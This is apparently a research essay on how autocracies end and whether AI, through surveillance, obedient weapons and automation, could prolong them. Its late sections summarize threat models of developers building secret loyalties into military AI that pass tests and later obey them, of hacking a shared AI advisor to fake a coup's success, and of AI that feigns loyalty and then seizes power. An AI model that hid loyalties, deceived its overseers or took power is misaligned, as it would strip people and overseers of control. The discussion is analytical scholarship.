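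Taiwan is their main example. The Kuomintang (KMT) fled there in 1949 after losing China's civil war, and ruled under martial law for 38 years. By the mid-1980s it could take credit for decades of rapid growth, and it regularly won the limited elections it allowed. But according to Inside Story, it also faced rising demands for reform and a growing Taiwanese-nationalist opposition. President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated a new, still illegal opposition party in 1986 and lifted martial law in 1987. The KMT won the first full legislative election in 1992, and its leader, Lee Teng-hui, won the first direct presidential election in 1996. The party lost the presidency only in 2000, when a popular defector split its vote, and regained it in 2008.

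According to Slater and Wong in The American Prospect (2012), the ruling parties of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia all conceded democracy while confident that they would stay in power. Treisman reads two of these cases differently. He lists Taiwan's Lee Teng-hui and Indonesia's B. J. Habibie among the "traitors" whose regimes had trusted them, and notes that furious party veterans later expelled Lee.

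Both accounts may be partly right about Taiwan. Chiang lifted martial law before Lee became president, so Lee didn't start the opening, though he may have taken it further than the veterans wanted. Indonesia is a weaker example of reform from strength, because Habibie's reforms followed an economic collapse and the protests that drove out Suharto.

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) waited longer to make concessions. In 1982 it won the presidency with 74 percent of the vote, against 16 percent for its closest rival. Six years later, after a debt crisis, its candidate officially received barely half the vote amid widespread accusations of fraud. The party accepted a fully independent electoral authority in 1996, soon after another financial crisis. It lost the presidency four years later, in 2000, whereas the KMT lost 13 years after martial law ended. Even this late concession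 didn't destroy the PRI, which won the presidency back in 2012.

A review of *From Development to Democracy*, Slater and Wong's 2022 book, describes authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient for this route. Singapore's ruling party is very strong and has not taken it. The theory is therefore better at identifying parties that could concede safely than at predicting which ones will. It also depends on what leaders expected at the time, and it is easy to assume they were confident because they later won.

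Michael Miller argues that democratization is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible, either because the rulers are already weak or because they expect to be strong in a democracy (quoted in Democracy Paradox, *Democratization Through Strength*, 2022). In Ghana, for example, Jerry Rawlings went from unelected dictator to elected president.

### Elections as moments of danger

Autocracies are more likely to break down in years when they hold an election for the country's leader, although many autocrats hold elections for decades without losing power. *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) separates the immediate effect of an election from its later effect, using 259 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2008. Elections for the leader took place in 10 percent of the years in the data, but 35 percent of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. That is a risk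 of about 18 percent in an election year and less than 4 percent in any other. After adjustment for income, growth and other differences, the risk was still five to seven times higher in election years, depending on the model and the years compared.

An election gives opponents a date to act together, and a poor result or obvious fraud can persuade military officers that the ruler is vulnerable. In March 1982, the military government's candidate won Guatemala's presidential election. Accusations of fraud led to protests and violence, and officers seized power about two weeks after the vote.

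Part of the short-term effect of elections on regime breakdown is true by definition, because a regime can lose an election only when it holds one. Half of all breakdowns occurred in election years, counting legislative elections. Lost elections account for about a quarter of endings in the Geddes data, so they could make up roughly half of the election-year breakdowns. When Knutsen and colleagues left out every breakdown that led to democracy, the short-term effect often remained, but not always.

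Rulers might also call elections because they are already in trouble. To check this, Knutsen and colleagues used the spread of elections in other countries, which can push a ruler to hold one however secure he is at home, and still found a higher risk. The effect was smaller but remained when they excluded elections in which no incumbent ran.

Elections may help a ruler who survives them. He learns where his opponents live, can offer some of them seats, and gives his party practice in mobilizing supporters. In one flexible model, these benefits outweighed the danger about six years after an election. A ruler who holds a presidential election every five years would face the next one before then, although some versions of the model put the turning point nearer four years. The later benefit is much less certain than the immediate risk, and the pattern appears only where more than one party could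 legally compete. In *Timing Matters*, Nygård (2020) argues that dictators may be able to offset some of the danger by holding elections less regularly.

Scholars disagree about whether Pinochet's 1988 referendum helped end his regime. Knutsen and colleagues cite it as a vote that seems to have played no independent part in the collapse, while Treisman counts it as a mistake that helped cause it. The events fit Treisman's account better. Pinochet's own constitution required a vote, so he couldn't easily have avoided one. But his advisers had seen a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, and they decided to make fraud impossible because they expected to win honestly. When Pinochet lost, he reportedly demanded a state of emergency, and the other members of the junta refused.

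### What awaits a ruler who leaves

A ruler considering an election or a negotiated exit has to think about what his successors will do to him. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of dominant-party rulers, and that leaders were safer if democracy came next.

The table below gives the rates for leaders who fell together with their regimes, and its last column uses them in a calculation. The calculation assumes that staying in power is worth 10 to a ruler, a safe retirement 0, and punishment −10. He can hand over power to a democracy now, or stay and risk being overthrown by a new autocracy.

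| Type of regime | Leader escaped punishment after democratization | Leader escaped punishment after a new autocracy | Risk of overthrow above which leaving is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 80% | 36% | 73% |
| Military | 63% | 37% | 84% |
| Personalist | 36% | 16% | 89% |

A party leader should therefore start negotiating while he still has about a one in four chance of survival, but a personalist ruler should hold on until his chance is about one in nine. The payoffs are invented, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Some of the democratizations behind these rates began with a violent overthrow, so a ruler who negotiates early may do better than average.

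Geddes and colleagues suggest that party leaders and officers fare better than personalist rulers because their party or army usually survives the change and can enforce a promise of immunity. A personalist ruler leaves nobody behind with both the power and the desire to protect him. Foreign governments might therefore push a party or military regime towards democracy by cutting aid, but they would probably also have to offer a personalist ruler a safe place to live.

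Even strong guarantees can fail to protect an autocrat who gives up power. Pinochet negotiated protections for the military after losing the referendum, and remained head of the army until March 1998. But his government had signed the UN Convention Against Torture the year before the vote, and prosecutors used it against him after British police arrested him in London in October 1998.

### Viktor Orbán's defeat

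Hungary's Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power. In Journal of Democracy's *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes argue that this was less unusual than it seemed. They identify 27 cases in 22 countries since 1999 in which an elected leader eroded democracy. In 20 of them, the leader left office before establishing a full autocracy. Six, including Orbán, lost a bid for re-election, and term limits stopped another six. In 15 of the 20, the next leader halted or reversed the erosion. The leaders had still spent an average of nine years in office.

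Entrenched autocracies fall much less often. Each year, 3 percent of regimes more than 30 years old end, and at that rate about 24 percent would end within nine years. The comparison is rough because Corrales and Stokes count leaders instead of regimes, and some of those leaders handed power to a chosen ally, as Andrés Manuel López Obrador did in Mexico.

Leaders like Orbán start with more obstacles to keeping power and have less to fear from defeat. He came to power in 2010 by winning a free election in an EU country with established opposition parties. He tilted the competition in his favour but did not ban his main opponents. A defeated prime minister can also reasonably hope to lead the opposition. His party had written an electoral law that gave extra seats to the largest party, which helped Tisza in 2026.

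*Post-illiberal Transitions* (Enyedi 2026) finds that elite splits played only a minor role in the recent defeats of governments like Orbán's, and that citizen mobilization and economic discontent mattered more. Hungary fits this only partly, because Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, was an insider in Orbán's party until 2024.

Botswana could belong to either group. Corrales and Stokes include it among their eroding democracies, but the Geddes data, which stop in 2010, classify it as an autocracy under the party that lost the 2024 election.

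Only two of the 27 cases, Nicaragua and Venezuela, became consolidated autocracies. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the opposition published tally sheets showing that Nicolás Maduro had lost by a wide margin. The electoral authority declared him the winner anyway, the courts and the army backed him, and he stayed in office for 17 more months, until American forces captured him.

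## What has AI done for autocratic survival so far?

The most direct evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its citizens comes from police purchases of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether local unrest led the police to buy these systems, and whether the systems then reduced unrest. The study compared prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county, quarter by quarter.

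The data on unrest come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and include 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020. The data on purchases come from a search of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 firms that make facial recognition. The search found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

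### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents than usual (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter.

This alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases. The police may already have been buying because they expected trouble, or a fast-growing city may have had both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues first checked the timing and found that purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest but much higher just after it. They then used the weather to predict unrest, because on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether anyone joins in but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. The police also bought more after unrest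 predicted this way, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the estimate made without weather data.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem for the second question, whether AI reduces unrest. Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest. Their estimates imply that weather leading to four extra incidents in a city whose police own an average amount of AI would lead to about three where police own one standard deviation more. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, while cameras without AI had no clear effect.

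Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not clearly reduce unrest. That makes it less likely that greater wealth or better government in the prefectures with police AI explains the result. Past unrest and ambitious local officials didn't explain it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The weather is close to random, but the police chose where to buy AI, so the places that bought it may differ in other ways. In the simplest version of the analysis, chance alone would produce an effect as large as the reported one-quarter reduction about one time in twenty. The estimate for hospitals and schools is in the same direction and about a fifth as large. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

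Only about a quarter of the incidents in the data are protests. Nearly half are "threats", such as a threat to boycott something, though the results were similar for each type. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so the study only partly covers the region where surveillance is most intense. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the authorities there combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population.

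Finally, a contract shows that the police bought a system, but they may not use it. If many systems go unused, the average must understate how effective the others are.

### Arrests instead of welfare

An earlier paper, Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), argues that a dictator who can't tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep much of the population content. If better information lets him identify his most determined opponents, Xu expects him to find it cheaper to arrest them.

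Suppose 1,000 people in a county are unhappy with the government, and 20 of them would organize a protest. Welfare that keeps the moderates at home costs $50 a person, and the county can't exclude anyone, so the total is $50,000. Detaining a suspect costs $1,000. Detaining every suspect is therefore cheaper than welfare if surveillance narrows the search to 40 people, at $40,000, but not if it leaves 60, at $60,000.

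Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a police surveillance programme that reached different parts of China at different times. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had completed it by 2005, ahead of 280 others. Counties in those prefectures spent an estimated 4 to 12 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere, while education spending showed no clear change.

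The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. These counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, a large difference when the average was 0.13. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, but he can't distinguish between these explanations with his data.

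The evidence for more arrests is better than the evidence for more security spending, because some of the extra money may only have paid for running the new systems. Most of the evidence also concerns older technology. The police added facial recognition to the cameras later, so we can't tell from Xu's results how much AI contributed.

They do fit a game-theory model that predicts that, as digital technology improves, autocrats will do more to stop protests before they start (*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Political Violence at a Glance, 2022).

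### Digital repression and regime survival

China has had only one regime throughout this period, so studies of its counties can't show whether surveillance makes regimes last longer. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017, using the Geddes data, which they extended to 2017. Their index of digital repression combines six expert ratings, none of which measures AI. The ratings cover censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and promoting social media that the government controls.

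The table shows what happened when the index was one point higher, slightly more than a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Average | Associated change |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protest in a year | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Regime collapse in a year, comparing different regimes | 3.8% | About 1.3 points lower |
| Regime collapse in a year, comparing a regime with its own past | 3.8% | Close to zero |

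The result for protest holds when a regime is compared with its own past, so lasting differences between countries can't explain it. Regimes that used more digital repression were also less likely to fall, but a regime that increased its use did not become detectably safer. Even the difference between regimes is a fragile result, because Frantz and her co-authors found no clear effect on survival with two other standard methods.

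A reduction of 1.3 percentage points in the annual risk of collapse is also too large to come from the measured drop in protests. Protests ended 23 percent of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, a risk of about 0.9 percent a year. The chance of protest fell from 58 to 53 percent, or by about a twelfth. If uprisings that end regimes became rarer in the same proportion, the annual risk of collapse would fall by less than 0.1 points. Digital repression might prevent large protests better than small ones, but a more likely explanation is that regimes with tight control of the internet are also strong in other ways. North Korea has the highest score for digital repression, and its rulers had kept power for decades before the internet existed.

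Regimes with high scores haven't always survived either. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest average score of the 89 and fell in 2011. Bangladesh's and Syria's were both in the top 20 and fell in 2024.

A modest benefit would be easy to miss with only 41 collapses to study, so the near-zero result doesn't show that digital repression is useless to a regime.

Frantz and colleagues also found that when governments increased digital repression, they tended to use more torture and political killing. This is consistent with Xu's finding on arrests. Better information seems to help governments find people to punish, and these findings give no sign that it makes governments less violent.

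### When repression spoils the data

AI systems learn from examples, and people who fear punishment provide fewer useful ones. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, he found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs it. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped.

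Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. They expected biased systems to do more harm in autocracies, where fewer people can openly point out mistakes. One of the three calls these arguments "plausibility claims" in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) and welcomes Yang's work as actual evidence.

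Distorted data may help the government as well as hurt it. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software to learn word meanings from either the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike or the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government often blocks. The two versions of the software associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom. Censorship software trained on Baidu Baike might miss criticism, but a chatbot trained on it might repeat official views without being told to.

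Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper called *AI-tocracy*, found that automated censors in China also make notably different decisions from human ones. They concluded that the automated system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law writes that human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. His example is people who held up blank sheets of paper to protest against China's COVID-19 restrictions, since a system trained on banned slogans can't detect a protest that has no words.

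Even an accurate system will produce many false alarms if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million would organize protests. A system that flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else lists nearly 11,000 people, of whom about 8 percent are organizers. A stricter system that flags half of the organizers and 0.1 percent of everyone else lists about 1,500 people but misses 500 organizers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers can't escape this trade-off and that they swing between angering innocent people and missing real threats. Its argument is about how such systems work, and it doesn't measure their effect on any regime.

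Opponents can also change how they communicate. Strauch and Weidmann's *Protest and digital adaptation* found that people in autocracies used Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, noticeably more after days with many protests. This shows that people try to avoid surveillance, but not how often they succeed, and Tor doesn't hide faces from cameras.

It isn't clear that AI has made control cheaper. Police departments in the facial recognition study hired fewer officers after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. But Law points out that nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced China's total spending on domestic security. A Taiwanese institute put that spending at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget.

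### Exports, language models, Russia and Iran

Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, according to Beraja and colleagues. But all 7,837 firms together made only 176 export deals. In the internet surveillance systems that China sells abroad, AI flags suspicious users and human analysts decide what to do about them, according to leaked documents described by Law. Neither source measures whether the governments that bought these systems became more secure in power.

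Most evidence on language models is about how they are used rather than the effects of that use. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users in China had used generative AI to monitor online discussion of human rights protests. A leaked dataset that surfaced that year appears to come from a project to automate censorship of Chinese public opinion.

Police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the Moscow metro in 2019, days after he rode it with a protest sign. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that using facial recognition against him had violated his rights. In Iran, UN investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university to identify women not wearing a headscarf.

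The Russian and Iranian governments have also continued to use cruder methods against large protests. Russia cut off mobile internet in parts of Moscow in 2019, and Iran shut down the internet nationwide that November and again in January 2026. Iran's regime survived the 2026 protests after its forces shot thousands of people, so its survival is poor evidence that AI keeps autocracies in power.

### The missing evidence on regime breakdown

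None of these studies shows that AI lowers the rate at which autocracies break down. Beraja and colleagues measured AI but not regime survival, and they say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright did measure survival, but their study has no measure of AI.

Fewer protests might make little difference to how long regimes last. Nobody has shown that police AI prevents a quarter of the uprisings that would otherwise end regimes, but if it did, the average annual risk of collapse would fall from 3.8 to about 3.6 percent, and a regime's chance of lasting thirty years would rise from 31 to 33 percent. Most of the incidents in the Chinese data were not attempts to overthrow the government, so reducing them may not reduce revolutions by the same proportion.

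China's record can't establish whether AI has helped autocracies survive. Before AI surveillance existed, regimes more than 30 years old failed at about 3 percent a year, so a regime of that age already had about a 74 percent chance of lasting another decade. The success rate of uprisings also began to fall before most governments could have bought facial recognition.

*How Authoritarianism Transforms*, an overview of research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparative work and case studies, but even a good comparison would need many more years of data. At the average rate, we would expect about six of 30 autocracies to fall in five years. If all 30 had used AI surveillance heavily and it had reduced their risk by a quarter, we would expect about four to fall. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of two.

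## Which ways of ending an autocracy could AI close off?

The AI that Chinese police have bought helps officers find people, but officers still have to make the arrests. More capable AI might also do the officers' work. To judge which endings this would prevent, we need to know which of them happened because people refused to do something the ruler needed.

### Rulers who need helpers

Around 1550, La Boétie, a young Frenchman trained in law, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how a single tyrant could mistreat a million people. He answered that the people help the tyrant do it. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. If they all stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him.

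Some of a tyrant's helpers matter more than others. La Boétie described a chain in which five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand below those run the provinces and the finances. The men closest to a tyrant could also be the most dangerous to him. La Boétie wrote that Roman emperors' guards killed more emperors than they saved.

Hume made a similar distinction two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so every government depends on people's opinions about what is right and what is in their interest. In his example, a sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals against their will, but he had to persuade the soldiers he used to do it.

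Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, turned this into a strategy. In his 1980 book *Social Power and Political Freedom*, he argued that a ruler depends on both the population and paid "helpers", and that the ruler's power weakens roughly in proportion to the help they withdraw. Recent cases suggest that who withdraws help matters more than how much is withdrawn. Sheikh Hasina fell when her army stopped helping her, although her police were still shooting. Iran's rulers survived protests in all 31 provinces because their security forces kept obeying.

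La Boétie also made refusal sound too easy. As Kuran's model shows, many people will refuse only if they expect others to, so a ruler can depend on people who never find a safe moment to stop helping him.

### Soldiers who never refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. A ruler could insist on versions that obey only him. They would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, and take over the work of officials who might leak documents and workers who might strike. Once secure, he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

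Forethought's report is mainly about how a small group could seize power, even in a democracy, but a dictator could use the same AI systems to keep it. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand that weapons obey him, and in a war there may be little time to debate the demand. Forethought expects public scrutiny to slow this down, but an autocrat would face much less of it.

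No data yet exist to test these scenarios. Forethought stresses that they require AI far more capable than the systems available when its report came out in April 2025. Replacing human soldiers and officials also requires governments and armies to use that AI widely.

A ruler could benefit long before machines replaced everyone, though. Suppose he needs 20,000 soldiers to hold the capital, and machines let one operator do the work of 20. The machines replace people at the bottom of the chain of supporters La Boétie described, and the ruler now needs only 1,000 operators. He can choose them all from his own clan, watch each of them closely, and pay them far more.

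However, each person who refused an order would take away a larger share of the ruler's force. If 500 people refused, the ruler would lose 2.5 percent of the 20,000 soldiers but half of the 1,000 operators.

### States that don't need taxpayers or workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from soldiers to the whole population. It argues that states have looked after their citizens largely because they needed them to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It suggests that this investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later. If AI produced most of a country's output, the government could tax that output and would have less reason to invest in people.

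Workers would also lose the power to strike, which Iran's oil workers used against the Shah in 1978. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats that power as a check on the concentration of wealth and authority.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in a series of essays, The Intelligence Curse. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. The first reason is already weak in an oil state. They expect AI to weaken it further, because oil wells still need workers and eventually run dry, while AI could replace workers throughout the economy, the army and the bureaucracy.

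Not all oil states neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt makes some rulers share the money, and Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970.

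Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove this second reason too. A government that could detect nearly every threat early and defend itself with cheap drones would not have to make concessions to prevent a revolt, and could take back concessions it had already made. The economic argument therefore depends on the military one. If AI can't stop revolts, a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still have to share its income with them.

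It is also unclear how much a ruler's security depends on whether he needs his citizens' money. The rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea both stayed in power for more than forty years, although they treated their populations very differently. Wright and colleagues estimate that halving a country's oil income adds less than one percentage point to the annual risk of a new autocracy replacing the old one. AI income might have a larger effect, but the comparison with oil gives no reason to expect one unless AI also replaces soldiers.

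### Which endings depend on refusal?

The table shows what people have to do for each route to end a regime, and how AI might stop or replace those people.

| Route | What people have to do | AI that could stop or replace them | What exists in late 2026 | How exposed the route is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection | Soldiers and police refuse orders | Weapons and robots that obey the ruler | Drones do some of the fighting, but people supply and command them | Very |
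| Uprising | Crowds gather and workers strike | Surveillance that finds organizers, and machines that replace strikers | Many police forces use AI surveillance. AI does some office work but little physical work | Very |
| Rebel victory | Fighters organize and government troops give up | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Governments and rebels both use drones | Partly |
| Coup | Insiders plot and other officers go along | Surveillance of insiders, and weapons that ignore the plotters | Rulers can monitor officers but can't do without them | Unclear |
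| Lost election or reform | Voters choose an opponent, or rulers give way | Propaganda, and better forecasts of the vote | Both exist, with uncertain effects | Mostly indirectly |
| Ruler's death | Nothing, but insiders must then agree on a successor | None for the death itself | None | Little |
| Foreign force or loss of a patron | Another government attacks or withdraws help | Stronger defences and home-made chips | Very few countries can make the most advanced chips | Little |

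Military defection is the ending AI could most easily prevent, because it consists entirely of soldiers refusing to serve the ruler. In the crises that Croissant and colleagues studied, most rulers whose armies stayed in barracks or sided with the opposition soon lost power. If those rulers had had enough AI-controlled machines to clear the streets, they would not have needed their armies.

AI could make uprisings both less likely to start and less likely to succeed. Surveillance can let a regime remove the first few people who would have brought out the rest, and this requires no robots. If a crowd forms anyway, it usually wins by persuading soldiers to stand aside or by bringing the economy to a halt, and machines that replace soldiers and workers could make both much harder. But even with obedient machines, a leader would still have to order the use of force. Gorbachev had soldiers who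 could have kept East Germany's communists in power, and he chose not to use them.

AI is less certain to prevent rebel victories, because cheap drones also help groups that have no air force. The rebels who took Aleppo in 2024 used such drones. The government's advantage would probably grow if the best weapons required large computing facilities that rebels could not hide or defend.

### Fewer plotters, better spies

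AI could make coups either rarer or more common. A plotter today has to recruit other people, and any of them might report him. Suppose a coup needs 20 recruits and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If AI lets five people do the work of 20, the chance rises to 59 percent. But the ruler can also use AI for surveillance. If that raises each plotter's chance of exposing the coup to 40 percent, even the group of five has only an 8 percent chance of staying secret.

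These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on whether AI does more to help plotters act without recruits than to help the ruler catch them. Forethought describes several ways a few people could take over an automated army. An official might already have the authority to command it. A developer might have built in a secret loyalty, so that the weapons pass every test and later obey him. A hacker might seize control of many weapons at once. Or someone with exclusive access to very capable AI might build a private force before anyone noticed.

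Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units didn't intervene, which Singh explains by arguing that officers join the side they expect to win. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI for advice. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right, that message could decide the outcome without a fight.

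A ruler could protect himself by buying weapons from several suppliers and giving them to different commanders. Forethought recommends something similar to democracies, so that no single person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. But a dictator who did this would again depend on several people, and commanders with weaker machines would have reason to resent those with stronger ones.

### Deaths, mistakes and foreign suppliers

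A ruler's death might endanger his regime more if AI had replaced most of the people around him. When an autocrat dies in office, the regime usually survives because insiders who want to keep their posts agree on a successor. Highly personalized dictatorships are the most likely to collapse when the ruler dies, and one whose AI systems obeyed only the ruler would be as personalized as a dictatorship can be.

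The autocrat would also face a new version of the crown-prince problem. If he gives his heir the means to command the machines, the heir can remove him. If he doesn't, nobody can legitimately control them when he dies, and several people may try. Forethought suggests that leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. But a dead ruler can't decide what to do about a problem he didn't foresee, and anyone able to change the instructions he left the AI would in effect have succeeded him.

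AI could keep a ruler from making some mistakes, such as calling a vote they would lose. It is less likely to help a ruler who, like Louis-Philippe, hears good advice and rejects it. A ruler who rewards agreeable answers may also end up with an AI that gives them.

A regime that relied on AI would also rely on the countries that supply its chips. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. A supplier could stop selling chips or refuse to repair the equipment. This pressure would probably work more slowly than the loss of a patron's fuel and cash, because chips the country already has would keep working for years. But a ruler who had replaced half his army with AI would find it hard to go back to using soldiers.

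Defeat in war depends on whether a regime's AI is better than its enemy's, so AI can't make every autocracy safer from foreign attack at once. Forethought thinks very rapid progress could give one country extreme dominance over all others. That might protect the rulers of the leading country, but it would make other autocrats easier to remove.

### Who would control the machines?

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend on the people who build, train and repair them. Suppose 200 engineers maintain the machines that replaced 20,000 troops. The soldiers could refuse an order, but some of the engineers might be able to redirect the whole army. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems. Most dictators would be outsiders with weaker AI, and Forethought expects such outsiders to have difficulty finding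 these loyalties.

Even if AI eventually does the engineering too, the ruler first has to get through a period in which he needs the engineers and they know he plans to replace them. Because of the commitment problem, he can't credibly promise to keep them on, so they have a reason to leave themselves a way back into the systems. On the other hand, 200 people are much easier to watch than 20,000, and engineers have less experience than generals in seizing power. The ruling coalition would probably become smaller and more unusual, but it would still exist.

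Robots are also developing more slowly than software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Even at $1 an hour, a robot working eight hours a day would cost about $240 a month, while a Syrian soldier earned perhaps $20 a month in 2024. A dictator in a poor country would therefore pay more for loyal robots than for soldiers, and might not be able to afford them in a crisis, when he most needed them.

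If capable AI software arrives before capable robots, AI will replace clerks, analysts and censors before it replaces soldiers and police, whose refusal to follow orders has most directly brought regimes down. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that automation will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens. For some years, then, a ruler might face more angry people while still needing human soldiers to control them.

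### Would they obey?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* also argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. Laws deter people by threatening punishment, but a machine has nothing to fear from punishment, so a government can't deter it from breaking the law or undermining the regime.

This is only partly convincing. Fear keeps some soldiers obedient, but soldiers also refuse orders because they have relatives in the crowd, expect to be tried if the regime falls, or haven't been paid. None of those reasons applies to a machine. If developers could train it to follow orders reliably, the ruler would not need fear to control it.

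The stronger objection is that developers may be unable to guarantee this. Forethought noted in 2025 that it was still hard to make AI systems keep to their rules when someone deliberately tried to trick them. Weapons with that weakness would endanger the ruler who owned them.

A ruler who expected to lose power within days might use an unreliable system anyway, and Forethought expects crises to lead to rushed deployment in democracies too. Soldiers tend to refuse orders when the crowd is large, peaceful and similar to themselves, so their refusal gives ordinary people some influence over the outcome. A machine's disobedience would not replace this, because there is no particular reason to expect a machine that oversteps its orders to do so in the protesters' favour.

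Forethought mentions an extreme case in which AI that only pretended to be loyal might help someone take power and later seize it for itself. That would end the autocracy without making anyone freer.

Developers could also deliberately design military AI to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training it to reject illegal orders, and more tentatively suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing at a country's own citizens. A company that exported weapons with these limits would give people in an autocracy some of the protection that a reluctant army gives them now. However, a dictator can change the law to make his orders legal, and the ban on firing at citizens would last only until his engineers learned to remove it.

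### How much longer would regimes last?

Coups, uprisings and rebels account for 59 percent of the endings in the Geddes data. If AI prevented all of them and changed nothing else, an annual failure rate of 5 percent would fall to about 2 percent. An autocracy's chance of lasting fifty years would then rise from about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) to about 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). The table also shows smaller reductions in the failure rate.

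| Effect of AI | Annual failure rate | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 8% |
| Prevents uprisings | 4.1% | 12% |
| Prevents uprisings and rebel victories | 3.8% | 15% |
| Prevents uprisings, rebel victories and coups | 2.0% | 36% |
| Prevents uprisings and rebel victories but doubles coups | 5.5% | 6% |

Most of the gain in regime security would come from preventing coups, but AI's effect on coups is less clear than its effect on the other ways autocracies end. If AI stopped every uprising and rebellion but made coups twice as common, the average regime would be slightly less secure than before.

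Entrenched regimes have a lower risk of ending. Those more than 30 years old end at a rate of 3 percent a year, and at that rate 22 percent would last another fifty years. Of the 30 such regimes that ended by 2010, coups, rebels or protests clearly ended 11, and another ten had mixed causes. Preventing endings like those 11 would raise the share that last another fifty years to 38 percent, and preventing the mixed ones as well would raise it to 64 percent.

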